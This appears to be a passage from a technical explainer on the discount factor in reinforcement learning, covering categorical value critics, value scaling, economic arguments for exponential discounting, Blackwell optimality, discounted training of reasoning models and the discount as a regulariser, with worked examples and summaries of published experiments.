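A critic can also output a probability for each of a fixed list of possible returns. Its value estimate is the average of those returns, weighted by the probabilities. C51, an Atari agent from 2017, uses 51 evenly spaced returns. *Stop Regressing* (Farebrother, Orbay and colleagues, 2024) places them between −10 and 10 in its experiments.

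C51 learns a distribution of returns as well as their average. To build a target, it converts each possible return z for the next state to r + γz, then divides that return's probability between the nearest values on its fixed list of returns. The converted returns are further apart when the discount factor γ is higher.

The two-hot method instead starts from an ordinary TD target and splits all the probability between the two nearest values on the list. The drone's value of 3.52, for example, lies between 3.2 and 3.6 on C51's list, so the method puts a probability of 0.2 on 3.2 and 0.8 on 3.6, which gives a weighted average of 3.52. HL-Gauss spreads the probability in a bell curve over about six neighbouring bins.

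None of these outputs can go beyond the ends of the list. In the experiments of Farebrother and colleagues, the list ended at 10, but with a discount of 0.99 and clipped rewards, values could in principle reach 100. An average clipped reward of 0.1 per step is enough for a value of 10. Any higher value is represented as 10 at most, and the excess can't be recovered. HL-Gauss also distorts values close to the limit, because it cuts off the part of the bell curve outside the range. With the settings in these experiments, a target of exactly 10 is represented as about 9.7.

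Farebrother and colleagues compared these methods on 60 Atari games. HL-Gauss performed best, ahead of C51 and squared-error regression, and it beat regression on about three quarters of the games. Two-hot did worse than regression. In a separate test with simulated robot arms, peak performance was 67% higher with HL-Gauss than with regression. But HL-Gauss and regression performed about equally on Atari when the researchers turned off the random repetition of actions that these experiments normally include.

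DreamerV3, an agent by Hafner and colleagues, combines a categorical output with exponentially spaced returns. It learns a model of its environment and trains its policy on runs that the model generates. The critic's list of returns extends from symexp(−20) to symexp(20), or about −485 million to 485 million, so saturation is rarely a concern. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning* describes this as a symlog encoding, but the critic's final output is in reward units.

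Suppose the list has one entry for each whole number on the symlog scale. A return of 100 then falls between the entries at 53.6 and 147.4. The two-hot target puts a probability of 0.505 on the lower entry and 0.495 on the upper one, so the average is 100 rather than its symlog, 4.62. In the gamble between 0 and 100 points, half the probability goes to the entry at 0 and the other half to the entries at 53.6 and 147.4, so the average is the correct 50. Averaging on the logarithmic scale and then applying symexp would give about 8.5.

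The training loss depends on the probabilities, not on the size of the returns attached to them, so large returns don't produce large updates. In an ablation on 14 tasks, Hafner and colleagues found that this output contributed to performance, though less than the objective for training the environment model. They also scale down large returns when training the policy, using the range between the 5th and 95th percentiles. This changes the policy's updates but leaves the critic's output in reward units.

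### Return-based scaling

Schaul and colleagues change only the size of the training error. They divide each TD error by σ, where

σ² = Var(R) + Var(γ) × E[G²]

R is the reward and G is the return. The variance of γ is above zero because γ drops to 0 at the end of each episode. In a task that never ends and has a constant discount, the second term disappears, leaving only the variance of the rewards. In an episodic task, a higher discount makes returns larger and so increases σ. The larger σ affects the speed of learning but not the values the critic learns to predict, so a return of 100 is still predicted as 100.

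The method made no meaningful difference to an Atari agent with one critic output at γ = 0.997. Schaul and colleagues attribute this mainly to Adam, a common training algorithm that already adapts the size of its updates. They also trained an agent with ten outputs, which covered five discounts from 0 to 1, each with clipped and unclipped rewards. The unscaled losses typically differed by a factor of about 100 between discounts, so some outputs dominated the training of the shared network. Scaling each output's errors separately greatly improved scores. They ran each of the 57 games only once per setting, so the results for individual games are less certain than the overall gain.

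### Recovering values in reward units

The table shows how each scheme represents a return of 100 and the information needed to recover it. The PopArt row uses μ = 50 and σ = 25, and the PPO row uses a spread of 20.

| Scheme | Reading for a return of 100 | Needed to recover it |
|---|---|---|
| Reward clipping | Depends on the individual rewards | Impossible |
| PopArt | 2 | Saved μ and σ |
| PPO reward scaling | 5 | Saved spread; impossible if clipping changed the rewards |
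| h with ε = 0.001 | 9.15 | The formula and ε; exact only without randomness |
| symlog with squared error | 4.62 | The formula; exact only without randomness |
| C51 or HL-Gauss, −10 to 10 | At most 10 | Impossible beyond the range |
| DreamerV3's categorical output | 100 | The list of returns |
| Return-based scaling | 100 | Nothing |

The formulas and the lists of returns are usually in the agent's code or configuration and stay fixed during training. The running statistics keep changing, so a designer who saves only the network's weights loses them. PopArt's raw outputs still rank actions correctly without them, because σ is positive and μ is the same for every action.

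Recent work still uses schemes from both ends of the table. *Improving Weak World Models Behind Strong Agents in Atari Pong* (2026) presents DreamerV3, which uses symlog-based targets, as a representative framework for agents that learn a model of their environment. In their 2025 study of continuing tasks, Wan and colleagues note that Atari agents commonly train on the sign of each reward (−1, 0 or 1) but are evaluated on the original scores. In their own Atari experiments, they treated the signs as the actual rewards so that training and evaluation used the same units.

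## The view that the discount defines the task

Even after a designer converts a critic's output back into reward units, the result is still an estimate of rewards weighted by γ. One view holds that this weighting is part of the agent's goal, so the rewards and the discount together define the task, and changing either one changes the task. The idea comes from economics, where a discount measures how much less a person values a benefit because it comes later.

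### Discounted utility and consistent plans

Economists usually trace the modern formula to a 1937 paper by Paul Samuelson. As Fievet (2021), in *Decision over Time as a By-Product of a Measure of Utility*, explains, Samuelson multiplied the utility of an income x at time t by an exponential weight:

V(x, t) = U(x)e^(−πt)

The rate π is constant, and e^(−π) plays the role of γ. Each extra year of waiting therefore has the same proportional effect, so someone who is indifferent between 1,000 euros today and 1,100 euros in a year is also indifferent between 1,000 euros in five years and 1,100 euros in six. Samuelson was trying to measure utility, and Fievet shows that the discounting formula was only a step towards that. Samuelson assumed the exponential weight and did not argue that people ought to use it.

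Strotz (1956), in *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization*, supplied an argument. He imagined a person who plans how to spread a fixed stock of consumption over time and is free to reconsider the plan later. Nothing unexpected happens in the meantime. The weight on each future date depends on its distance from the present, so every weight changes as time passes. The person keeps to the original plan only if the relative weight of any two future dates stays the same as they draw closer. The weight must therefore fall by the same proportion in each unit of time:

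λ(t) = kᵗ

This is the discount weight from reinforcement learning, with k in place of γ.

Non-exponential discounting can make an agent abandon its own plans. Suppose a reward t steps away has weight 1/(1+t), and the agent can take 10 points at one moment or 15 points one step later. Five steps before the first reward, the 10 points are worth 1.67 and the 15 points are worth 2.14, so the agent plans to wait. When the first reward becomes available, the 10 points have their full value and the 15 points are worth only 7.5, so the agent takes the 10. With exponential weights, the agent compares 10 with 15γ at any distance, so it waits whenever γ is above 2/3.

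TD learning relies on the same property. The target r + γV(s′) multiplies everything after the first reward by a single factor, so the plan that looks best for the next state still looks best when the agent reaches that state.

Consistency determines the shape of the discount but not its size. Discounts of 0.5, 0.99 and 1 all produce consistent plans. Strotz also pointed out that his proof gave no reason why anyone should discount in this way. The proof applies only to weights that depend on distance from the present, so a person who puts extra weight on a fixed calendar date, such as a birthday, can also make consistent plans.

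### Rational preferences without a fixed discount

Pitis (2019), in *Rethinking the Discount Factor in Reinforcement Learning*, asked whether rational preferences must have a fixed γ, and found that they need not. The preferences in question are between prospects. A prospect is a starting state together with a policy for everything that follows. Pitis places seven conditions, or axioms, on them:

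- The first four are standard conditions from expected utility theory. They ensure that a single number for each prospect can represent all of an agent's preferences, including those between gambles.
- The fifth makes the agent indifferent between two policies that produce the same behaviour from a given state.
- The sixth, dynamic consistency, resembles Strotz's condition. The agent must rank two plans the same way just before an action and just after it.
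- The seventh requires the effect of the distant future on the total to shrink towards zero.

Together they imply that the utility U of taking action a in state s and then following policy Π has the form

U(s, a, Π) = R(s, a) + Γ(s, a) × E[U(s′, Π)]

This has the same structure as a TD target, except that the discount Γ can differ between states and actions. It can even exceed 1 for some of them, provided that future value is still discounted in the long run. The economists Meyer and Epstein had derived similar formulas with the discount capped at 1. They assumed that every sequence of states and actions has a bounded utility, even a single step repeated forever. Pitis objects that an agent needs no preferences about impossible sequences, such as a chess game that repeats the same opening move again and again.

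A fixed γ below 1 satisfies all seven axioms, but so do some preferences that no fixed γ can represent. Pitis gives the example of an agent that walks forever along a cliff with three parallel paths. It can jump down to a lower path but can't climb back up. Staying on the low path forever has a utility of 100, the high path 50, and the middle path 0. If a designer sets γ to 0.9 and chooses rewards that give the best plans their correct utilities, staying on the high path is worth −30 and staying on the middle path −20, so their order is reversed. The same reversal occurs at every γ below 1.

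The axioms therefore support treating discounting as part of an agent's preferences, but they don't favor using a single number for the discount. They also concern how a rational agent should choose. According to a review that Pitis cites, discounted utility has little empirical support as a description of how people choose.

### A fork where the best action changes twice

Samiei, Precup and Masset (2026), in *Adaptive Multi-Horizon Reinforcement Learning*, give a small example of γ deciding which action is best. An agent at a fork can go left and receive 10 points immediately. If it goes right, it receives 0, then 50, then −50. Going left is worth 10 at any discount, while going right is worth

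50γ − 50γ²

| Discount | Left | Right | Better action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10 | 4.5 | Left |
| 0.3 | 10 | 10.5 | Right |
| 0.5 | 10 | 12.5 | Right |
| 0.7 | 10 | 10.5 | Right |
| 0.9 | 10 | 4.5 | Left |
| 1 | 10 | 0 | Left |

Setting the two values equal gives γ² − γ + 0.2 = 0, so the better action changes at discount factors of about 0.28 and 0.72. At a low discount factor, the 50 points are too far away to matter much, and at a high one, the loss that follows nearly cancels them. In between, the gain has enough weight relative to the loss that the action leading to both has the higher value.

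A higher γ therefore doesn't always simply move an agent from a "short-term" choice to a "long-term" one. It does in a second fork from the same paper, where going left again gives 10 points and going right leads to 200 points four steps later. The better action there changes only once, at a γ of about 0.47.

As with the drone and the 5-point chest, an agent can learn the correct values for its discount and still miss the best undiscounted score. The agent with γ = 0.5 goes right and ends with 0 points instead of 10. On the view that γ defines the task, the agents with γ = 0.5 and γ = 0.9 have different goals.

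But γ only defines a task together with the rewards. Pitis proves that, for preferences that satisfy the axioms and have a best policy, a designer can pick any γ below 1 and find rewards that reproduce both that policy and its values. The required reward for each action is its value minus γ times the expected value of the next state. For the fork at γ = 0.5, going right is worth 12.5 at the start, 25 one step later and −50 at the last step. To get the same values at γ = 0.9, the designer would change the rewards on the right from 0, 50 and −50 to −10, 70 and −50:

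−10 + 0.9 × 70 + 0.81 × (−50) = 12.5

The 10 points on the left stay as they are. The guarantee covers the best policy, but worse policies can end up in the wrong order, as the cliff example shows.

### Blackwell optimality and the shortest successful path

A policy is Blackwell optimal if it is best for every γ from some threshold up to, but not including, 1. David Blackwell introduced the idea in 1962. At the first fork, going left is Blackwell optimal because it is better at every γ above 0.72. In the drone's world with the 4-point chest, collecting the coins is Blackwell optimal because the coins are worth more at any discount between 0 and 1, although the two paths tie at γ = 1.

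Ayoub, Asadi and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning*, worked out what this means for tasks with a pass/fail reward at the end. The agent receives 1 if it succeeds and 0 if it fails, within a fixed limit on the number of steps. Let p be a policy's probability of success and L the average number of steps in its successful runs. For γ close to 1, the policy's discounted value is approximately

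p × (1 − (1−γ)(L−1))

The error in this approximation shrinks with the square of 1 − γ. As γ approaches 1, the term with L becomes very small, so a policy with a higher p has the higher value regardless of how long it takes. If two policies have the same p, the one with the smaller L has the higher value. A Blackwell-optimal policy therefore maximises success first and then, among equally successful policies, takes the shortest successful path on average.

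The paper illustrates the need for a high γ with three policies. With specific numbers filled in, they look like this:

| Policy | Success rate | Average steps | Value at γ = 0.9 | Value at γ = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 100% | 3.2 | 0.79 | 0.46 |
| Roundabout | 100% | 3.6 | 0.76 | 0.40 |
| Hasty | 80% | 2 | 0.72 | 0.56 |

The direct policy beats the roundabout one at every discount factor γ between 0 and 1. It beats the hasty one only when γ is above about 0.83. Below that, the agent prefers the hasty policy, which saves a step or so but fails a fifth of the time.

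Ayoub and colleagues prove that a threshold below 1 exists whenever the agent chooses from a finite set of policies. The difference in value between any two policies is a polynomial in γ, which can cross zero only finitely many times, so there is a last crossing before 1. Their general bound on the threshold is too loose to help a designer choose γ. For a problem with ten states (counting each time step separately), a fixed start, deterministic moves and rewards of 0 or 1, the bound guarantees the result only for discounts within about 10⁻¹⁵⁴ of 1. The real threshold may be much lower, as it is in the example, but the designer must find it by trial.

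### Discounted training of reasoning models

Ayoub and colleagues applied this to language models that write out their reasoning before answering a maths problem. Each token (a word or part of a word) counts as a step. A program checks the final answer, and the reward for correctness is

γᴷ if the answer is right, 0 if it is wrong

where K is the number of tokens in the reasoning. At γ = 0.999, a right answer earns 0.86 after 150 tokens and 0.82 after 200. The model could then give up almost 5% of its right answers in exchange for saving 50 tokens on each of the others, and break even. Over hundreds of steps, even a discount this close to 1 can put accuracy at risk.

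The researchers trained four models with GRPO, a method that compares several answers to the same question instead of training a critic. The experiments therefore test how a discounted objective changes behaviour, and provide no direct evidence about critics. The researchers trained and tested the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 8B on two sets of maths problems, GSM8K and MATH. They trained Phi-4 and the larger Qwen2.5 on a third set and evaluated them on four other tests.

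| Model | Test | Accuracy, undiscounted (%) | Accuracy, discounted (%) | Tokens, undiscounted | Tokens, discounted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | GSM8K | 91.06 | 91.07 | 218 | 170 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | MATH | 64.80 | 64.55 | 491 | 385 |
| Llama 3 8B | GSM8K | 80.87 | 81.07 | 125 | 109 |
| Llama 3 8B | MATH | 24.48 | 24.75 | 328 | 258 |
| Phi-4 | AMC 2023 | 51.00 | 61.00 | 1,134 | 716 |
| Phi-4 | AIME 2025 | 14.00 | 19.33 | 1,264 | 800 |
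| Phi-4 | Minerva | 28.46 | 29.85 | 554 | 318 |
| Phi-4 | Olympiad | 36.91 | 35.67 | 1,060 | 708 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | AMC 2023 | 50.00 | 59.50 | 737 | 582 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | AIME 2025 | 10.00 | 10.67 | 891 | 700 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | Minerva | 27.21 | 27.43 | 522 | 437 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | Olympiad | 35.13 | 34.76 | 798 | 684 |

Answers became shorter in every row, by 13% to 43%, while accuracy stayed about the same or rose. The larger gains in accuracy are uncertain. AIME 2025 has only 30 problems, so over five runs Phi-4's improvement amounts to 29 right answers instead of 21.

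The published results label these runs only as discounted or undiscounted, without giving the value of γ. For each model and dataset, the researchers tried several discounts, discarded those with lower training accuracy than the undiscounted run, and kept the one with the shortest answers of the rest. This selection makes the preserved accuracy less surprising. In a separate experiment with Qwen3 1.7B, lower discounts reliably shortened the answers but could also reduce accuracy, as the theory predicts.

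A model that changes too quickly during training can learn to stop early and lose its ability to reason, so the researchers penalised large departures from a recent copy of the model. When they discounted the whole response instead of just the reasoning, accuracy on GSM8K fell by 0.5 to 1 percentage points. The model sometimes left out formatting tags that the checking program needed, or dropped zeros from long numbers.

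This is a favourable case for the view that γ belongs to the task, because long answers take time and computing power and the designer wants shorter ones. The designer could also express that preference through the reward, for example with a small penalty per token. Ayoub and colleagues argue that such penalties lead to the same ordering, accuracy first and length second. But a penalty per token also applies to wrong answers, which earn 0 at any length under their discounted reward.

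### A Crafter agent that walks into lava

A discount can also create a preference that the designer did not intend. *Visualizing the World Model in an Agent's Value Function* (Naderi, Akherati and Chen, 2026) studies the critic of a PPO agent trained at γ = 0.99 in Crafter, a simplified two-dimensional version of Minecraft. The agent receives 1 point the first time it completes each of 22 achievements, such as collecting a diamond. It also loses 0.1 points for each unit of health lost and gains 0.1 for each unit regained.

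The critic's predictions start high and fall to nearly zero as the agent uses up the achievements. The agent has no memory of earlier steps, but its inventory shows how far it has progressed. Naderi and colleagues swapped only the inventories between early and late states from the same episode. In 89.1% of the 10,000 episodes, the critic predicted a lower value for each state with the late inventory than with the early one.

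Once few achievements remain, most of the future reward comes from changes in health. Without discounting, losing a unit and later regaining it adds up to zero. With discounting, the loss counts for more because it comes first. If the agent regains the unit 25 steps later, the pair is worth

−0.1 + 0.1 × 0.99²⁵ = −0.022

Walking into lava ends the episode with no negative reward, so for an agent with nothing else to gain, ending the episode is slightly better than losing and regaining health.

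Of the 10,000 episodes, 69.0% ended in lava. The share was 78.0% when the agent had collected a diamond and 64.2% when it had not. The critic's predicted value was negative in 71.84% of the states just before the agent entered the lava. Naderi and colleagues conclude that the agent ended its episodes to avoid further losses. They then trained another agent with a penalty of −2 for dying. This agent no longer walked into lava in this way, and it did much better on the two hardest achievements, collecting a diamond and eating a plant.

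The study did not vary γ, so we can't tell from it how much of this behaviour comes from the discount. Even without a discount, the agent might choose lava to avoid losing points by starving. In 99.2% of the states just before lava, its food, water or energy was at 2 or below (out of 9), so it could expect to lose health soon. At γ = 1, starving to death from full health loses 0.9 points, while dying in lava loses none. Discounting weakens this reason to choose lava. If the agent lost one unit of health every 25 steps, starving would lose only 0.31 points at γ = 0.99. The discount therefore makes recovering from an injury look worse and starving look better, and the study doesn't separate the two effects.

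The death penalty doesn't separate them either, because it changed the reward and left γ at 0.99. It does show that the discount alone was not enough to produce the behaviour. Each agent also had only one training seed, so another run could give different rates. Training the same agent at several discounts, with several seeds each, would be a more direct test.

### Choosing γ by an undiscounted score

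The main objection to this view is that researchers often choose γ by trying several values and keeping the one with the best undiscounted score. Samiei and colleagues did this in a grid world where an agent collects 40 rewards worth 1 point each. They trained agents at ten discounts from 0.5 to 1 and compared their total rewards and their rewards per step. The best discount was 0.938 when the rewards lay close together and 0.969 when they were more spread out. If γ were part of the task, nine of the ten agents would have been judged on a task they weren't trained for. The tenth, with γ = 1, was trained on the undiscounted objective but did not get the best score.

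Ayoub and colleagues also used undiscounted accuracy to decide how far they could lower γ. Their discount is partly a preference for short answers and partly a setting to tune, and they would give up much less accuracy for shorter answers than the formula γᴷ implies.

Defenders of the view can reply that the trained policy reflects γ, whatever the designer's reason for choosing it. The match may be imperfect, because common policy-training updates don't exactly follow the discounted objective. Suppose a designer picks 0.938 because it gave the highest total in the grid world, then trains an agent with the same discount in a larger one. The agent can reach either 1 point in 5 steps or 20 points in 60 steps, but not both. At γ = 0.938, the single point is worth 0.73 and the 20 points are worth 0.43. An agent that learns these values correctly will take the single point and finish 19 points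 short of the best undiscounted score.

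## The view that the discount is a regulariser

A regulariser is a change to training that keeps a model from fitting its data too closely, though it usually adds some systematic error. On the regulariser view, a low discount helps because it stops the agent from relying on long-range predictions that its data or network can't support. In one of Samiei and colleagues' grid worlds, a discount of 0.938 gave the best undiscounted score. The designer's preferences about timing can't explain this result, because the score counts rewards equally whenever they arrive.

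Suppose an agent must choose once between two buttons. The left button gives 5 points immediately and the right one gives nothing. Either button then leads, with probability 0.5, to a good state that gives 1 point at every step forever, and otherwise to a state that gives nothing. Left is therefore better by 5 points at any discount. The agent doesn't know the probabilities, so it tries each button 10 times and then plans as if the observed frequencies were exact.

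Say the good state follows left 4 times and right 6 times. The estimated probabilities then differ by 0.2. At γ = 0.99, reaching the good state is worth 99 points, so the agent credits the right button with 19.8 extra points and wrongly presses it. At γ = 0.9, the good state is worth only 9 points, the extra credit is 1.8, and the agent correctly presses left. The table shows how often chance alone leads to the wrong choice:

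| Tries of each button | Wrong choice at γ = 0.9 | Wrong choice at γ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.6% | 41% |
| 100 | Almost never | 22% |
| 1,000 | Almost never | 1.2% |

The low discount can also lead to the wrong choice. If the right button really led to the good state with probability 0.6 and the left one with probability 0.4, pressing right would be better by 14.8 points at γ = 0.99. An agent planning at γ = 0.9 would still press left, and more data would make that choice more certain.

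### The cost of a shorter horizon

The largest possible cost follows from a policy that gets the maximum reward, Rmax, at every step. Its value is Rmax/(1−γₑ) at the evaluation discount and Rmax/(1−γ) at the training discount. The difference is

Rmax(γₑ − γ)/((1−γₑ)(1−γ))

If rewards are never negative, lowering the discount from γₑ to γ reduces any policy's value by at most this amount. The same amount limits the loss, measured at γₑ, when an agent plans perfectly with γ instead. The policy that is optimal at γₑ loses at most this amount when it is evaluated at γ. The agent's policy does at least as well at γ, and evaluating it at γₑ instead cannot lower its value.

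For rewards of at most 1 and γₑ = 0.99, no policy can earn more than 100 points, and the limit on the loss is 50 points at γ = 0.98 and 90 at γ = 0.9. At γₑ = 1 there is no finite limit. Actual losses can be far smaller. The drone that chose the coins over the 5-point chest, for example, lost only 1 point. *On Structural Properties of MDPs that Bound Loss Due to Shallow Planning* (Jiang, Singh and Tewari, 2016) identifies properties of the rewards and the dynamics that limit the loss when the agent's model is accurate.

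Petrik and Scherrer (2008), in *Biasing Approximate Dynamic Programming with a Lower Discount Factor*, proved the bound while trying to explain a surprising result in Tetris. The score counts the lines a player removes, no matter when, so the evaluation discount is 1. Their method repeatedly updated an approximate value function based on standard features of the board. It removed about 4,000 lines per game with γ = 1 and a little over 20,000 with γ between 0.84 and 0.88, even though the effective horizon was then only six to eight pieces. The scores are averages over ten training runs, with 100 games each.

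The Tetris agent's problem was an inexact value function, whose errors build up over repeated updates. The standard upper bound on the resulting loss grows with 1/(1−γ)³ if each update's error is proportional to the size of the values, while the loss from using a short horizon changes more slowly. In an example with γₑ = 0.9 and a 1% error per update, the combined bound is lowest at a training discount of about 0.8.

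Petrik and Scherrer don't think this fully explains the result, because the standard error bounds become very loose near γ = 1. In one small example at γ = 0.999, a common bound is 1,000 times the true error. They suggest that sparse rewards matter more. A Tetris row is ten squares wide and a piece fills four, so removing a line takes 2.5 pieces on average. Approximation errors occur at every step, so a lower discount removes more error than reward. By this argument, though, a lower discount helps only when the errors are very large. In their example, with γₑ = 0.99 and a training discount of 0.89 or less, the approximation error has to reach about 40% of the largest possible value. The argument explains why a lower discount could help, but it doesn't account for the fivefold rise in the score.

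### More policies can look optimal

Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues (2015), in *The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy*, studied the other source of error, a model estimated from limited data. They fixed the states, actions and rewards and asked how many policies could be optimal if the environment's dynamics were allowed to be anything at all. At γ = 0, only the immediate reward matters, so there is just one such policy unless two actions tie. As γ rises, the set can only grow. For γ close enough to 1, it contains at least

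|A|^(|S|−2)

policies, where |A| is the number of actions and |S| the number of states, provided that the best available reward isn't the same in every state. With 10 states and 2 actions, that is at least 256 of the 1,024 possible policies.

The set never loses a policy as γ rises, because slowing the environment down can offset the increase. For example, any environment with γ = 0.9 can be changed so that the agent stays in its current state on about 91% of steps, collecting the same reward again each time. If γ is then raised to 0.99, every policy has exactly ten times its original value, so the same policy is still best.

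A larger set of candidate policies makes overfitting easier. With few observations, the estimated dynamics contain accidental patterns, and at a high discount more of these patterns can change which policy looks best. Jiang and colleagues tested this on 1,000 random environments with 10 states and 2 actions, using γₑ = 0.99. They estimated the dynamics from 2, 5, 10 or 20 observations of each action in each state, then found the best policy for the estimated model at different discounts.

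In the estimated model, a higher training discount always gave a better policy. In the real environment, performance improved and then got worse as the discount rose, and the best discount was higher when there were more observations. The researchers saw the same pattern when they collected the data as short runs of random actions, which is closer to how an agent would gather it.

Jiang and colleagues also prove a limit on the total loss. With probability at least 1 − δ, it is at most the cost of the shorter horizon plus

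(2Rmax/(1−γ)²) × √(ln(2|S||A||Π|/δ)/(2n))

where n is the number of observations per state and action and |Π| is the number of policies that could be optimal at γ. This part grows with γ and shrinks with more data, so an intermediate discount usually minimises the sum. The limit is too loose for choosing a discount in a small problem. With 10 states, 2 actions, 20 observations each, rewards of at most 1, γ = 0.9 and δ = 0.05, it comes to about 207 points if all 1,024 policies count (90 for the shorter horizon and 117 for the limited data), but no policy can lose more than 100 at γₑ = 0.99. The experiments are stronger evidence that the effect matters in practice.

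### A low discount as a penalty on large values

The planning argument concerns which policy an agent picks. A related result describes the critic itself. TD learning with a low discount produces exactly the same network weights as TD learning at the evaluation discount with an added penalty on large values. Amit, Meir and Ciosek, in *Discount Factor as a Regularizer in Reinforcement Learning*, prove this by rearranging a single update. At the training discount γ, one TD step changes the weights by

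α(r + γV(s′) − V(s))∇V(s)

Here α is the learning rate and ∇V(s), the gradient, is the direction in weight space that raises V(s) fastest. Taking the factor γ/γₑ out of the brackets gives

α(γ/γₑ)((γₑ/γ)r + γₑV(s′) − (γₑ/γ)V(s))∇V(s)

The next state's value now has the evaluation discount in front of it. An ordinary TD step would subtract V(s) once, but this one subtracts it γₑ/γ times. Splitting off the excess gives

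α(γ/γₑ)[((γₑ/γ)r + γₑV(s′) − V(s))∇V(s) − ((γₑ−γ)/γ)V(s)∇V(s)]

Everything before the final minus sign inside the square brackets is ordinary TD learning at γₑ, with the rewards multiplied by γₑ/γ and the learning rate by γ/γₑ. The rest is a step that reduces λV(s)², where

λ = (γₑ − γ)/(2γ)

because the gradient of V² is 2V∇V. If both versions start from the same weights and see the same data in the same order, every step is identical, so they end with the same weights.

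For γₑ = 0.99 and γ = 0.9, the penalty coefficient λ is 0.05, the rewards grow by 10%, and the learning rate shrinks by about 9%. Suppose r = 1, V(s) = 5 and V(s′) = 8. The update with γ = 0.9 is proportional to 1 + 0.9 × 8 − 5 = 3.2. In the penalised version with γₑ = 0.99, the TD error is 1.1 + 0.99 × 8 − 5 = 4.02. The penalty subtracts 2 × 0.05 × 5 = 0.5, which leaves 3.52, and the smaller learning rate reduces this to 3.2.

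Even a λ of 0.05 has a large effect. If the agent receives 1 point at every step forever, the scaled rewards alone would give a value of 110 at γₑ = 0.99. The penalty reduces this to 10, the correct value for γ = 0.9.

The penalty applies to the critic's output, not directly to its weights. It matches L2 regularisation, a standard method that penalises the squares of a model's weights, if the critic is a table with one entry per state and every state appears equally often in the data.

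### Tests in grid worlds and on simulated robots

Amit and colleagues tested the effect in 1,000 random grid worlds with 16 squares each. One square had an average reward of 1, and the others had averages between −0.5 and 0.5. A move could fail and leave the agent where it was, with a random failure rate for each square. The critic estimated the values of a policy that moved at random, using a limited number of 50-step runs. The researchers compared its estimates with the true values at γₑ = 0.99.

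With little data, training at a lower discount brought the estimates closer to the true values for a discount of 0.99, even though the training targets used the wrong discount. Scoring only the ranking of the states gave similar results. A lower discount helped at every data size with LSTD. This method solves for the values directly instead of approaching them through many small updates, so slow training at high discounts can't be the whole explanation.

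In further tests, a lower discount helped more when the data covered the states evenly. It also helped more when the environment mixed slowly, meaning that the agent's location depended on its starting point for a long time, so a short run may show only part of the environment. But according to the abstract for a talk on *Discount Factor as a Regularizer in Reinforcement Learning*, fast mixing favours a lower discount. One remark in the paper agrees with the abstract, while the paper's experiments and conclusion support the slow-mixing result. Either could make a lower discount more useful, since fast mixing can reduce the bias it causes, while slow mixing leaves more estimation error for it to remove.

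Amit and colleagues also trained simulated MuJoCo robots with TD3, an algorithm that trains a policy and a critic together. They allowed at most 200,000 steps of experience, used 20 random seeds per setting, and judged the agents by undiscounted reward. Discount factors of around 0.99 worked best with 200,000 steps, while lower ones were generally better with less experience, for example 0.8 on Ant, a four-legged robot. But each agent made one training update per step of experience, so agents with less data also had less training. The robot results therefore don't show how much of the benefit of a lower discount factor comes from reduced overfitting and how much from short-horizon values being quicker to learn.

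L2 regularisation worked about as well as a lower discount in the grid worlds. It did better on some robot tasks and worse on others. A designer with little data can therefore sometimes keep the full horizon and regularise the critic in another way.

### Uneven data

In the derivation, the penalty λV² acts only when a state appears in the data, so rarely visited states receive little of it and unvisited states receive none. This is a weakness, because estimates based on few observations are the least reliable and would normally need the most regularisation.

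Rathnam, Parbhoo and colleagues (2023), in *The Unintended Consequences of Discount Regularization*, reach a similar conclusion for agents that plan with an estimated model. They show that planning at γ(1−ε) gives the same best policy as planning at γ in an altered world. In that world, the agent jumps with probability ε at each step to a random state drawn from a fixed distribution that doesn't depend on its current state or action. The possible jump adds the same expected amount to the value of every action in every state. In a continuing task, this constant bonus changes the values but not the best policy.

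Mixing the observed dynamics with a fixed distribution has the same effect as adding imaginary observations to the real ones. When a designer lowers the discount from γ to γₚ, the number of imaginary observations is

(γ − γₚ)/γₚ × the number of real observations

Lowering the discount factor from 0.99 to 0.9 therefore adds 1 imaginary observation to an action seen 10 times and 100 to an action seen 1,000 times. A more common choice would add the same number to each, say 10. The imaginary data would then make up half of the total for the rare action but only about 1% for the common one.

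Rathnam and colleagues compared the two approaches on three small tasks, including the random environments from Jiang and colleagues' experiments. Adding the same number of imaginary observations everywhere gave better policies than the other approach over a range of regularisation strengths. The researchers drew states and actions uniformly at random, so the counts differed only by chance and the data weren't badly skewed.

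They also derived a separate strength for each state and action, based on the number of observations and an estimate of how random the outcomes are. This method beat the lower discount on all three tasks without tuning. In a simulator of brain tumour growth under chemotherapy, it came close to the best result from methods with a single strength. Their formula is designed to give accurate dynamics, which don't guarantee a good policy. A longer follow-up, *Rethinking Discount Regularization* (Rathnam, Parbhoo and colleagues, 2024), tested similar corrections for agents that learn values without a model. These did worse than the model-based method, and also worse than using a single strength everywhere.

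*Learning to Combat Compounding-Error in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2019) varies the planning horizon instead of the discount factor. The agent learns how much its model's errors accumulate around each state, and plans further ahead where the model is more accurate. In the paper's experiments, this made policy learning significantly more efficient.

Poor coverage is most serious in offline reinforcement learning, where the agent learns from a fixed data set and can't collect more. *On the Role of Discount Factor in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2022) derives a bound on the loss with the same trade-off, in which data sets that are small or have poor coverage call for a lower discount factor. It also shows that lowering the discount factor is equivalent to a form of pessimism about the model. For example, when rewards are never negative, lowering γ from 0.99 to 0.9 is like adding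 a 9% chance at each step that the run ends with no further reward, which is the worst possible outcome.

### Low discounts and uneven action gaps

A low discount can fail even when the best policy doesn't depend on γ. Take a long corridor with a single reward of 1 at its right end. Going right is best at any discount above 0 and up to, but not including, 1. If the agent needs d more moves to collect the reward, going right is worth γ^(d−1). Going left first wastes two moves, so it is worth γ^(d+1). The action gap, meaning the difference between the best action's value and the next best, is

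γ^(d−1)(1 − γ²)

| Discount | Gap with 1 move left | Gap with 50 moves left | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.020 | 0.012 | 1.6 |
| 0.9 | 0.19 | 0.0011 | 175 |

Van Seijen, Fatemi and Tavakoli (2019), in *Using a Logarithmic Mapping to Enable Lower Discount Factors in Reinforcement Learning*, argue that the gaps cause problems more because they are uneven than because they are small. A network that shares its weights across all states may make errors of similar size everywhere. At γ = 0.9, an error of 0.01 is harmless near the reward but nine times as large as the gap at the far end of the corridor.

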